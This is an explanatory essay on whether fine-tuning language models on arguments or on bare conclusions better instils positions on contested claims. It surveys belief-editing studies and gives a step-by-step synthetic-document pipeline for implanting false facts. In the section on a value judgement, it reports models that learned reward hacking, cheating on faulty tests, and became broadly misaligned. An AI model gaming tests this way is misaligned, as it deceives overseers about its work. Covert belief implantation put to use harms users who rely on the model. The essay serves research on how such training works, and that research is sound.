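# Training Language Models on Arguments or on Conclusions Alone for Contested Claims

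## Conclusions, arguments and contested claims as training data

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text from the web, books and code. Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge. It also gives the model some leanings on disputed questions, because people argue about politics, morals and economics all over the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose. Developers may use it to teach the model a polite manner, a company's house style or a position on a disputed question.

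A developer who wants the model to hold such a position can write training texts that only state the position, which is conclusion-only training, or texts that also give the reasons for it, which is argued training. Anyone who has taught people would probably expect argued training to work better, but this is less certain for a language model, because the training procedure treats both the reasons and the position as tokens to predict.

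The usual procedure is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies example texts, the model predicts them token by token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right tokens more probable. Two formats are common for the examples. A chat item pairs a user's question with the reply that the model should learn. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) follows the standard practice of masking the question so that the model is trained only on the tokens of the reply. A document item is plain text with no user in it, and the model normally learns to predict all of it. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses this format to train a model on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. The documents in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) include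 news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary, each in its own training row.

### Claims, reasons and the missing answer key

A claim is a statement that someone puts forward as true or right. It becomes the conclusion of an argument when someone offers support for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises, commonly called reasons, support a conclusion. A rationale is a written explanation attached to an answer in training data, and it may contain little argument. In *WT5?!* (2020), an early experiment with such data, the training target for one film review was the label "negative" followed by the explanation that the acting was terrible.

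In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and adding premises cannot change that. In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on thousands of machine-generated arguments of this kind. After training on three simple patterns, the model could also complete conclusions for more complicated patterns. The training arguments stated every premise, and their conclusions followed from those premises. Arguments over policy usually leave some premises unstated (logicians call such an argument an enthymeme) and support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, so a new premise can weaken or overturn the argument.

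A contested claim is one on which informed people disagree and for which there is no agreed answer to train or grade a model against. Arguments on both sides are not enough to make a claim contested, since people also argue that the Earth is flat.

The encyclopedia's distinction between theoretical and practical arguments helps to sort these disagreements. Theoretical arguments support a claim that one could in principle verify, while practical arguments justify the value of a course of action. Whether a large rise in the minimum wage would put low-paid workers out of work is a dispute of fact, and it has a true answer even while economists disagree about it. Whether it is unjust to pay a full-time worker too little to live on is a dispute of value, which employment statistics would not settle. Most political positions mix the two. Someone who opposes a large rise in the minimum wage needs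 the prediction about job losses and also a view on how many lost jobs would be too many in exchange for better pay in the jobs that remain. Even the factual claim is somewhat vague, because there is no agreed threshold for a "large" rise.

With a school mathematics problem the answer key does two things. It lets a developer throw away bad reasoning before or during training, and it lets an evaluator grade the result. The method in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) depends on the first. The model proposes rationales, the algorithm learns only from those that end in the correct answer, and the method assumes that a good rationale leaves no doubt about what that answer is. For the minimum-wage claim the assumption fails. A careful economist can write a good rationale that ends in yes, and another can write a good one that ends in no. The filter still runs, but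 all it can check is whether a rationale ends in the position that the developer chose beforehand. Grading has the same trouble, since accuracy has no meaning without a key. (Training by reward, on reasoning steps or on final answers, inherits the problem.)

### Four training items for one claim

Take the minimum-wage prediction as the position to train, and suppose the user's question is "Would a large rise in the minimum wage cost low-paid workers jobs?" The shortest possible training item is a bare answer to it:

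> Yes. A large rise in the minimum wage would cost low-paid workers jobs.

A document can assert the same claim without ever defending it. Here is a short news item of the kind that a synthetic document pipeline might produce:

> The county job centre will open a second office in March. A large rise in the minimum wage would cause low-paid workers to lose jobs, and the centre expects more visitors once the new rate takes effect. Staff will run evening sessions for cleaners and kitchen workers. The county has doubled its retraining budget because the higher minimum wage will cause such workers to lose jobs.

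There is reasoning in this text, but it runs the wrong way to count as argued training. The claim serves as a premise for something else (a bigger retraining budget), and nothing in the text supports the claim itself. An argued answer to the user's question does supply support:

> An employer keeps a job open only while the work brings in at least what it costs. A large rise in the minimum wage makes some of the lowest-paid work cost more than it brings in. Employers then cut shifts, leave vacancies unfilled or buy machines. So yes, a large rise in the minimum wage would leave fewer jobs for low-paid workers.

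This argument is an enthymeme. It takes for granted that low-paid work now earns about what it brings in, so that there is no slack for a higher wage to use up. The best-known objection goes for exactly that premise. An employer with few rivals for staff has wage-setting power: it can pay less than the work is worth to it, and if the law then makes it pay more, it may keep everyone on. An argued document can take up the objection:

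> A large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate low-paid jobs. Employers cut jobs that cost more than they bring in, and a large rise puts many low-paid jobs in that position. Critics reply that many employers have little competition for staff and pay less than the work is worth to them, so they can absorb a higher wage and may even hire more people. That is true of a small rise, but a large one would push wages above what the work is worth even to these employers, and they would cut jobs too.

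The reply shifts the dispute to the size of the gap between pay and worth, which is an empirical question. But a model trained on this document sees the objection together with an answer to it, which the other three items don't provide.

The four items also differ in ways that have nothing to do with reasons:

| Item | Reasons for the claim | Words | Times it states the claim | Tone | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
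| Bare answer | none | 13 | 1 | curt | chat |
| Asserting document | none | 62 | 2 | news report | document |
| Argued answer | yes | 63 | 1 | explanatory | chat |
| Argued document | yes, with a reply to an objection | 112 | 2 | opinion column | document |

In practice, a data set meant to assert a claim can also contain a fair amount of argument for it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models, mostly with documents but in one experiment with chats. They print a sample chat meant to teach that cakes should bake at 450°F. The reply gives the false temperature four times and lists four reasons for it, including a dark crust and faster rising. Researchers should therefore check what synthetic documents and chats contain before classifying them as conclusion-only training.

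The published data closest to the minimum-wage example come from *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 separately on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. The three sets of answers differ in tone and in which side they take, but none gives conclusions without explanations.

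### What the loss counts

Training minimises a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives the right tokens low probability. For supervised fine-tuning, *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) gives the standard definition, which for a single training item comes to:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x) + \log p(z_2 \mid x, z_1) + \dots + \log p(z_T \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{T-1})\big]$$

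Here x is the question, and z₁ to z_T are the tokens of the target text. The model predicts each token from the question and the target tokens before it. The loss for the training set is the average over its items. A document has no question, so the earlier part of the text serves as x.

For the bare answer the whole loss is −log p(conclusion | question). For the argued answer the target is the reasons followed by the conclusion, and because probabilities multiply along the text, their logarithms add:

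$$\log p(\text{reasons, conclusion} \mid \text{question}) = \log p(\text{reasons} \mid \text{question}) + \log p(\text{conclusion} \mid \text{question, reasons})$$

Raising the first term trains the model to produce these reasons when given this question, and raising the second trains it to draw this conclusion when given the question and those reasons. Training on the bare answer raises log p(conclusion | question), where the conclusion comes straight after the question, and this quantity does not appear on the right-hand side.

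Training a model on an argued answer can have no effect on its one-word answers. This would happen with a model that is only a giant table, with a separate count of next words for every possible preceding text. Training it on the argued answer adds one count for "An" right after the question, one for "employer" after that, and so on down to "yes" after the full set of reasons. The model will then argue its way to yes when asked to explain itself, but the ratio of "Yes" to "No" directly after the question stays the same.

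Real models share weights across contexts, so training on one context also affects the model's outputs in others, though how much has to be measured by experiment. But there are two reasons to expect that training on a conclusion along with its arguments will strengthen the model's tendency to state that conclusion less than its place in the text would suggest.

Good reasons make the conclusion easy to predict. Suppose that before training, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 straight after the question and 0.95 after the reasons. The loss on that token is then 0.92 in the bare answer and 0.05 in the argued one. Training pushes the token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.60 in the bare answer and 0.05 in the argued one, so the push is twelve times weaker in the argued answer. These figures are invented, but a model can start with a high probability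 for the conclusion given the reasons. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, put arguments for one side into the prompt, without any training, on 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B said it agreed with the viewpoint at issue on 3% of the questions without the arguments and on 47% with the arguments listed before the question.

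The other is length. In the argued answer above, the last sentence has 14 of the 63 words. Ordinary fine-tuning weights all tokens equally, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes how, in safety classifiers, long reasoning then dominates the loss and dilutes the signal from the short final label. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) addresses this by giving reasoning tokens and answer tokens separate weights. A study that leaves the weights equal mostly trains the model to write reasons.

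That is not to say that the reasons term leaves the model's position alone. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the chance that it ends at the conclusion is an average over all the reasons it might write:

$$p(\text{conclusion after reasoning} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{reasons}} p(\text{reasons} \mid \text{question})\; p(\text{conclusion} \mid \text{question, reasons})$$

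*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) uses this decomposition to break one hard inference into two easier ones. Suppose the model writes about labour costs half the time and then says yes with probability 0.95. The other half of the time, it writes about wage-setting power and then says yes with probability 0.20. Overall, it says yes 57.5% of the time. If training on arguments raises the share of labour-cost reasons to 90% and changes nothing else, that figure rises to 87.5%. The model now brings up labour costs more often, but it is no better at weighing either consideration, and its one-word answer may still be yes 40% of the time.

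A model can score much lower when it answers directly than when it reasons in writing first. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared the two modes on 25 tasks without changing the models' weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% when it answered directly and 69% after reasoning, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52% and 77%. Those tasks have right answers, so the gap is in accuracy. On a contested claim, the same gap would mean that the model takes one position when it answers directly and another after reasoning, and a study that tested only one mode would miss the difference.

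### Reasons before or after the answer

Many data sets put the answer first and the explanation second, as *WT5?!* did. The loss then splits differently:

$$\log p(\text{conclusion, reasons} \mid \text{question}) = \log p(\text{conclusion} \mid \text{question}) + \log p(\text{reasons} \mid \text{question, conclusion})$$

The first term is now exactly the loss on the bare answer, and the model learns the reasons only as text to write after stating its position. A language model produces text from left to right, so reasons it has not yet written cannot condition the answer. The argued document above uses both orders, stating the claim once before any reasons and again after all of them.

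Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, compared training on labels alone with training on labels plus a rationale, placing the same rationale either before or after the label. Their models predicted from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a person who will develop dementia above one who won't; guessing scores 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.782 with labels alone, 0.738 with the rationale before the label, and 0.814 with the rationale after it. Qwen3-8B scored 0.771, 0.676 and 0.788 in the same three conditions. A clinical expert who rated a sample of the rationales judged them sound.

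Su and colleagues suggest a cause that is also relevant to contested claims. Another model wrote the rationales after being shown the correct label, so the trained model learned to predict labels from explanations written with knowledge of the answer. In use, it has to write its own explanation without that knowledge. Every argued item for a contested claim is produced the same way, since the developer picks the position and then has reasons written for it. The analogy is limited because the right label in the dementia data differs from person to person, and a plausible explanation can point to the wrong one. In a dataset built to train one position, the label never changes, so a model can do well without learning to distinguish between cases.

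Training on reasons that follow an answer can still affect a model's later answers. The loss on the reasons also adjusts how the model processes the question and answer before them, and the model uses the adjusted weights the next time it answers. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) trained models to answer first and justify afterwards, which improved performance over prompting alone in 91% of the settings they tested. Training a model to state a contested position and then give reasons might likewise have more effect than training it on the position alone, though it can't make the position depend on those reasons at the moment of answering.

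A weaker design trains on both orders at once. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions about images with a loss that sums the two orders, each with the same rationale. Qwen2.5-VL gave the same verdict in both orders on 58% of contradictory image-text pairs before training and 93.5% after. This increase can't be credited to either order, or to the rationales rather than the labels, because all the fine-tuned models were trained on both orders, with rationales and labels.

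### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If training on arguments shifts a model more than training on conclusions alone, the cause may be the reasons themselves or something that accompanies them. Five such confounders need to be controlled, and the first two conflict with each other.

A difference in the number of tokens can confound a comparison between argued and bare conclusions. Slocum and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and the false facts typically began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. An argued set several times as long as the bare one could cross that range on volume alone. Giving both sets the same number of tokens removes this difference but creates another, in how often the conclusion is stated. If a bare answer is 13 words long and an argued one is 63, the bare set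 will contain nearly five times as many answers, and so nearly five times as many statements of the claim. Those statements matter too. When Slocum and colleagues had poor documents rewritten to restate the false fact more clearly and directly, belief in it rose substantially, while making the documents more realistic did much less.

Padding avoids the conflict by keeping the number of statements in the conclusion-only set the same and making up its length with text that gives no support. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which trains a video generator with the help of explanations, uses a stricter version in which each item keeps its answer but gets an explanation of matching length from another item with the same answer. Cisneros-Velarde made a similar swap with arguments in the prompt, and agreement consistently fell when the arguments belonged to a different question. For the minimum-wage claim,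 the swap would keep the conclusion but put the reasons for, say, a ban on billboards before it. If that trains the position as well as the real reasons do, the content of the real reasons made no difference. If the real reasons work better, the result is slightly harder to interpret, because the swapped items also teach the model that conclusions need not follow from what precedes them.

Of the possible confounds, variety in the training texts has the effect most like the one people hope reasons will have. Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but a large difference when they tested whether the model used the fact in related reasoning. Argued texts tend to be more varied than assertions, since there are many reasons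 for a position and only so many ways to state it. A study could easily find that training on arguments generalizes better when variety accounts for the whole difference.

The tone of training data can change a model's behavior even when the content stays the same. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their academic economics answers in the style of a chat assistant, the ideological shift on other topics became weaker. The effect was starker in their food-safety data, where one set kept accurate advice but imitated a wellness magazine. The model trained on that set scored 0.58 for pushing back when users voiced dangerous delusions, compared with 0.74 for the original model. Arguments tend to sound more scholarly than bare conclusions, so the conclusion-only texts have to be as scholarly in tone as the argued ones.

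The last difference to control for is format. Slocum and colleagues found that chats implanted a false fact less well than documents when only the assistant's tokens counted in the loss, as is usual, but did as well as documents when the user's tokens also counted. A comparison between bare chat answers and argued documents therefore changes the format and the share of the text that the model learns from, as well as the presence of reasons. A clean comparison keeps the format and loss mask the same, using either chat answers with and without arguments or documents with and without arguments.

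## What a model has learned when it repeats a trained claim

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the claim that a large rise in the minimum wage would cause low-paid workers to lose their jobs, then asks the model about the claim and gets an answer that agrees with it. Training could have changed the model in at least four ways that would produce that answer.

The model may have picked up only a habit of producing the sentence when someone asks about minimum wages. It may have acquired a belief, meaning that it now relies on the claim when it forecasts, estimates or gives advice. "Belief" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about experience. The model may have become better at arguing for the claim, which doesn't require believing it. Or it may have taken on a character, such as a free-market newspaper columnist, who would agree with the claim and also have firm views on other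 issues, such as rent control.

One training run can do several of these things at once. Still, some test can distinguish any two of them, provided the tester also runs it on the model from before training.

| To tell apart | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Habit and belief | Ask how many retraining places a county should plan for after it raises its minimum wage from $12 to $20, without mentioning job losses | A belief raises the estimate; a habit leaves it alone |
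| Habit and arguing skill | Raise the objection that employers with wage-setting power can absorb a higher wage | Skill yields a reply to the objection; a habit yields the claim again |
| Habit and character | Ask whether cities should cap rents | A character brings the columnist's view of rents; a habit changes nothing |
| Belief and arguing skill | Ask for the best case for the claim and, in a separate conversation, for the retraining estimate | Skill improves the case only; a belief moves the estimate even if the case is clumsy |
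| Belief and character | Make the model the planner for a food bank that must not run short, and ask how the wage rise will affect demand | A belief still shapes the forecast; a character drops away with the role |
| Arguing skill and character | Ask for a neutral summary of a report on wages | A character slants the summary unasked; skill shows only when someone wants an argument |

No single row is conclusive. The columnist would also plan for more retraining places, so a higher estimate shows that the model has learned more than a habit, but it may still have learned a character. The food-bank test fails if training has fixed the character so firmly that the model keeps it when given a different role.

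There is some evidence that what a model says, and how well it argues, can differ from what it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a judge model rated four models' arguments as clearer and more relevant when the models argued against their own prior beliefs, so the quality of a model's case is a poor guide to its beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied truth probes to models speaking as people whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus, such as Aristotle. A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text) and predicts whether the model represents a statement as true. Prompts, examples in the prompt and supervised fine-tuning all changed what the models said, with little change in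 what they represented as true. A method for training personas into a model shifted those representations somewhat more. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. A model can therefore take on a character without adopting its beliefs, but some ways of training a character also change what the model believes.

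### Three ways to implant a claim

Most of what researchers know about whether a model believes a claim or repeats it out of habit comes from belief editing, which tries to change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, the most thorough study, Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of implanting false facts. False facts are useful because the model starts out with the opposite answer, so any change is easy to see.

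A direct weight edit treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object. To change the standard temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, the AlphaEdit method searches for the layer of the network that holds the existing fact and records the activations there for the subject and the new object. It then computes a small change to one weight matrix that makes the subject lead to the new object. It restricts this change to directions that ordinary Wikipedia text does not use, to protect the model's other knowledge. The facts in the study were longer than one sentence, so the researchers split each into single-sentence claims and edited all of them in. This format suits arguments poorly because the edit can add each premise as a separate fact but does not link it to the conclusion it supports. Slocum and colleagues had a similar problem when short edits left the model unable to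 connect the claims into one story and longer ones made the edit noisy.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (text the model receives before the conversation), each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that produced the strongest belief.

Synthetic document fine-tuning took the most work:

1. Write a "universe context", a description of several paragraphs of a world in which the false fact is true.
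2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then specific ideas within each type, and then write the documents.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a fixed tag at the start of every document, exclude the tag from the loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Fine-tune on 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages.

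Step 4 addresses a side effect. Without the tag and the web pages, models brought up the implanted fact where it did not belong. One model that had learned a false story about the approval of an ALS drug mentioned the drug when someone asked what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. A model trained on a political position could do the same, and a tester might mistake this for strong conviction. The documents for one fact cost about $80 to generate.

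### How deep the implanted facts went

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, normally one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. Nine were egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. Five misstated events from before the model's training cutoff, including a Kansas vote on abortion, and five were about later events.

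The study judged belief depth by three criteria. The first was generality, whether the model used the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it. For the cake fact, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The second was robustness, which they tested by telling the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, by asking it to find the error in a text containing the fact, or by having another model debate it. The third was how the model's internal representation of the fact compared with that of ordinary true statements, which they tested with truth probes.

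Weight editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false claim widely but often abandoned it under pressure. Document training did well on both generality and robustness, except on some of the egregiously false claims. The model given the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More reasoning time did not help models reject the false claims. In tests on Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning switched between the false claim and the true one in 10% of cases or fewer.

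Prompted facts also passed the standard truth probe, even though the model stopped affirming them when questioned, so that probe is a weak test of belief by itself. A stricter probe, trained with implanted facts among its examples, identified most of the false ones. It missed all five facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The result for the later events is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had chosen surprising true events, and the false versions were often more plausible to the unedited model.

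In the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 had four turns to point out contradictions and talk the model out of the implanted claim. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment in 2022, with 59% against it, but in the implanted story it passed 52% to 48%. In the published transcripts, the document-trained model defended the story by citing high rural turnout and a campaign message about "reasonable restrictions", both taken from the universe context. The prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic". But the challenger argued poorly, telling the document-trained model that such a thin margin could hardly have had such immediate legal effects and never mentioning the actual result. Evidence had more effect than argument. Belief in the false account dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the true one, although a search result supporting the false account swayed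 the unedited model about as much.

A fact's prior plausibility, taken as the probability the unedited model gave to the false answer, explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. This suggests that contested claims should be fairly easy to implant, since a model trained on text from both sides probably gives each some probability. But none of the 24 facts was a contested claim, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the things they did not study.

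Their measures would also need changes. The grader sorted open-ended answers into those that fit the false version and those that fit the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. On the minimum wage, this scoring would discard a good answer such as "economists disagree, and it depends on the size of the rise." The researchers trained the truth probe on simple statements about whether something is, for example, a company or an artist. The probe might carry over to a prediction about jobs, but it is unclear what its output would mean for a claim that low pay is unjust.

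Experiments by Slocum and colleagues bear on the difference between believing a claim and playing a character who believes it. Labelling every training document as false had little effect on belief in the more plausible facts. But when they trained a model on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the fact was true, the model showed no belief in the fact once they removed the prompt. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role and left its ordinary answers alone. They also put models in situations where a false answer would do real harm. Models told to pretend gave up subtle facts and false past events much more often than document-trained models did, which gives some support to tests like the food bank, where a wrong forecast does harm. Training on opinion columns in one strong voice might likewise teach a model to play a columnist more than to believe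 the columns' claims, though these experiments didn't test that.

### A value judgement that passed the tests

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used the same document method to implant a belief closer to a value judgement. Their roughly 56,000 documents presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, as compatible with good behaviour in an AI. The reason given was that such exploits help developers find and patch weak spots. Afterwards, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea in related tasks and maintained it in debate, so the behavioural tests indicated that the belief was deep.

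The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, on coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat. Models that learn to cheat this way often become misaligned more broadly. A prompt telling the model during this training that cheating is acceptable prevents the spread, so a real belief that cheating is acceptable should have prevented it too. Training on the documents did not prevent it and, if anything, made it worse. The document-trained models ended with combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the prompt.

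Jose and Stastny propose that training on documents can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, in this case the link between cheating and being bad. In a second experiment, their documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, a link the model did not already have, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those stances. This is one claim tested on one model. But a pretrained model already has associations on both sides of most political questions, so training it to take a side probably means overriding some of them. A model could defend its new position on the minimum wage in every test and still behave unexpectedly after further training on a topic such as labour disputes.

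### The reasons inside the documents

By design, a universe context includes background, corroborating reasoning and implications as well as the claim, so Slocum and colleagues' results do not show how much a model can learn from assertion alone.

The context for one subtle falsehood, that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, includes a mechanism (the brain prefers proportions based on the golden ratio) and evidence from an analysis of 14 million trades and a set of brain scans. It also describes consequences, including a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23% once it took the effect into account. All of this is invented, but it has the form of an argument. When the trained model was asked to advise a university on its finance curriculum, it cited the brain scans, the trades and the hedge fund. The experiment is therefore closer to argued training than to conclusion-only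 training, although the model was trained on reasons and consequences together.

Slocum and colleagues varied their documents in several ways, and some of the comparisons come close to testing what the reasons contribute. In the least varied condition of their document variety test, they replaced the documents with paraphrases of the universe context, and the model used the fact much less in related reasoning. A paraphrase of the context keeps its reasons, so repeating a claim along with its reasons is evidently not enough for a deep belief. In another comparison, varied documents beat plain expository text about the fact when the total number of tokens was equal. Neither comparison shows whether varied documents *without* reasons would have done just as well.

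A third comparison tested credibility, since a respected institute's endorsement is some reason to accept a claim. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and belief in the fact did not change. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Appeals to authority seem to add little, but every version of the documents kept the mechanisms and evidence, which are what people usually mean by an argument.

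Researchers could settle this by writing three universe contexts for each fact: one with reasons and consequences, one with only reasons, and one with only consequences. They would then generate equally varied documents from each context. At about $80 per set of documents, all three sets would cost about $240 per fact.

### A fact in the prompt, with no reasons

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* covers the case where a model receives a claim without any support. Sutradhar and Roger wanted one model that would accept any false fact in its prompt, so they would not need to train a new one for each fact. Each training example had a false fact in a marked field of the prompt, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. They trained the model to predict only the document. At test time, the field held a fact that the model had not seen in training.

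An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source, which helps to separate belief from following instructions. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new ones but met the standard at most 20% of the time, because it usually cited the prompt.

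Under push-back, models given a fact in the prompt kept it less often than models trained on about 10,000 documents about it, across all categories of fact. In this test, a user first asks whether the model is sure, since reliable sources disagree, and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the prompted models for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, narrowed the gap but did not close it. That round also makes the scores harder to trust, because it trained the models on something close to the measure of belief.

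The reasons in the documents may have made the beliefs sturdier. But those models were also trained on thousands of repetitions of the fact, and their weights were changed specifically for it. Either could explain the difference.

The prompted models did produce arguments. One prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B contained a single sentence about an invented theorem that central banks must raise interest rates during deflation. When asked for talking points for an interview with a central banker, the model made up a proof, an official handbook that had adopted the theorem, and a 1937 rate rise after which the American economy grew by 8.4%. A model that gives reasons for a trained position may have made them up on the spot, so they are not evidence that its training supplied any reasons.

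Sutradhar and Roger also found that adding more short question-and-answer pairs, whose answers simply accepted the false fact, did not raise the belief rate. They attribute this to the lack of reasoning in the pairs, which gave the model no practice in using the fact for other tasks. But the pairs were added to a large set of documents, so the result is weak evidence of what training on such pairs alone would do.

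### Beliefs learned from their consequences

A model can also pick up a belief from texts that never argue for it and rarely state it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, coping habits, memories and explanations of events. If so, it might be possible to infer the belief from these reactions.

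The researchers chose six core beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 343 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Only the replies differed between beliefs, not the events or questions. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

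They then tested the models with 96 situations written by clinicians, each with six possible replies, one per belief. A model's choice was the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. Five groups of questions covered things the models had not been asked about in training: statements of the core belief itself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. On these, each model picked the trained belief about 17% of the time before training, and that share rose by 14 to 24 percentage points afterwards, depending on the model. Models trained on emotionally neutral replies to the same events showed no such pattern, and shared wording explained little of the shift.

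The effect extended to unrelated tasks. In all five sets of models tested, those trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were more likely than their "capable" counterparts to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. On questions that both could answer correctly, they said "I don't know" about three to six times as often.

The average shift on the untrained questions varied considerably with how the training presented the reactions. The table gives this shift for the same sentences in four settings.

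| Presentation of the same sentences | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in all four settings, so how much they learned does not by itself explain the differences. Grammatical person does not explain them either, since the first-person thought record had less effect than the report of Sam's thoughts. Wu and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies, though the settings also differed in format. Even the worksheet kept more than half the effect. A developer who wants a model to know about a view without adopting it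 can't rely on attributing the view to someone else.

No reply in this training gave an argument for the belief, so a model can acquire a belief without seeing arguments for it. However, training without arguments can still include more than bare conclusions. The short news item about the county job centre gave no reason to expect job losses, but it mentioned a larger retraining budget, which is how someone who expected them would respond. A few thousand items like it might teach the belief quite well. If so, a comparison that removed the reasons but kept such consequences would show little difference between the two kinds of training, even though training on bare answers might work much worse than either.

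It is unclear whether the models learned a belief or a character. Thinking oneself incapable is close to a personality trait, and the model was told during training that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt, or no prompt, the effect shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The models' judgements about other people moved by similar amounts, including judgements about someone called Jordan who never appeared in training. People who feel incapable do not usually conclude that others are incapable too, so the models may have learned something broader, such as a tendency to explain any event by someone's incompetence.

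Beliefs about the minimum wage differ in that they concern the world rather than the speaker. One could train a model on the remarks of a café owner who takes the job losses for granted ("The new rate starts on Monday, so I've told Dana there won't be any summer shifts") and then ask it for the county's retraining estimate. Wu and colleagues did not test such beliefs or present their models with contrary evidence. A belief learned from its consequences might withstand objections as well as the document-trained story about Kansas, or the model might drop it at the first objection because it has learned no reply.

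## Training with explanations on questions that have known answers

The belief-editing studies never removed only the reasons from the training text, but researchers who work on questions with known answers have been making roughly that comparison for years.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) is an early data set of this kind, built from 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair is labeled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and online workers explained the labels in their own words. In one pair, the first sentence has an adult holding a stick and the second has an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained that holding a stick requires a hand, so the adult isn't empty-handed.

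Camburu and colleagues worried that models get labels right for bad reasons. A model given only the second sentence still gets 67% of the labels right, because words like "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions. When they had such a model write explanations, only about 7 in 100 were correct, so correct explanations are much harder to produce from surface cues than correct labels. But training on explanations didn't improve label accuracy. A model that chose a label and then explained it scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for one trained on labels alone. In another version, one network wrote the explanation and a second picked the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy dropped to 81.6%, though the share of correct explanations in small hand-checked samples rose from 35% to 50%.

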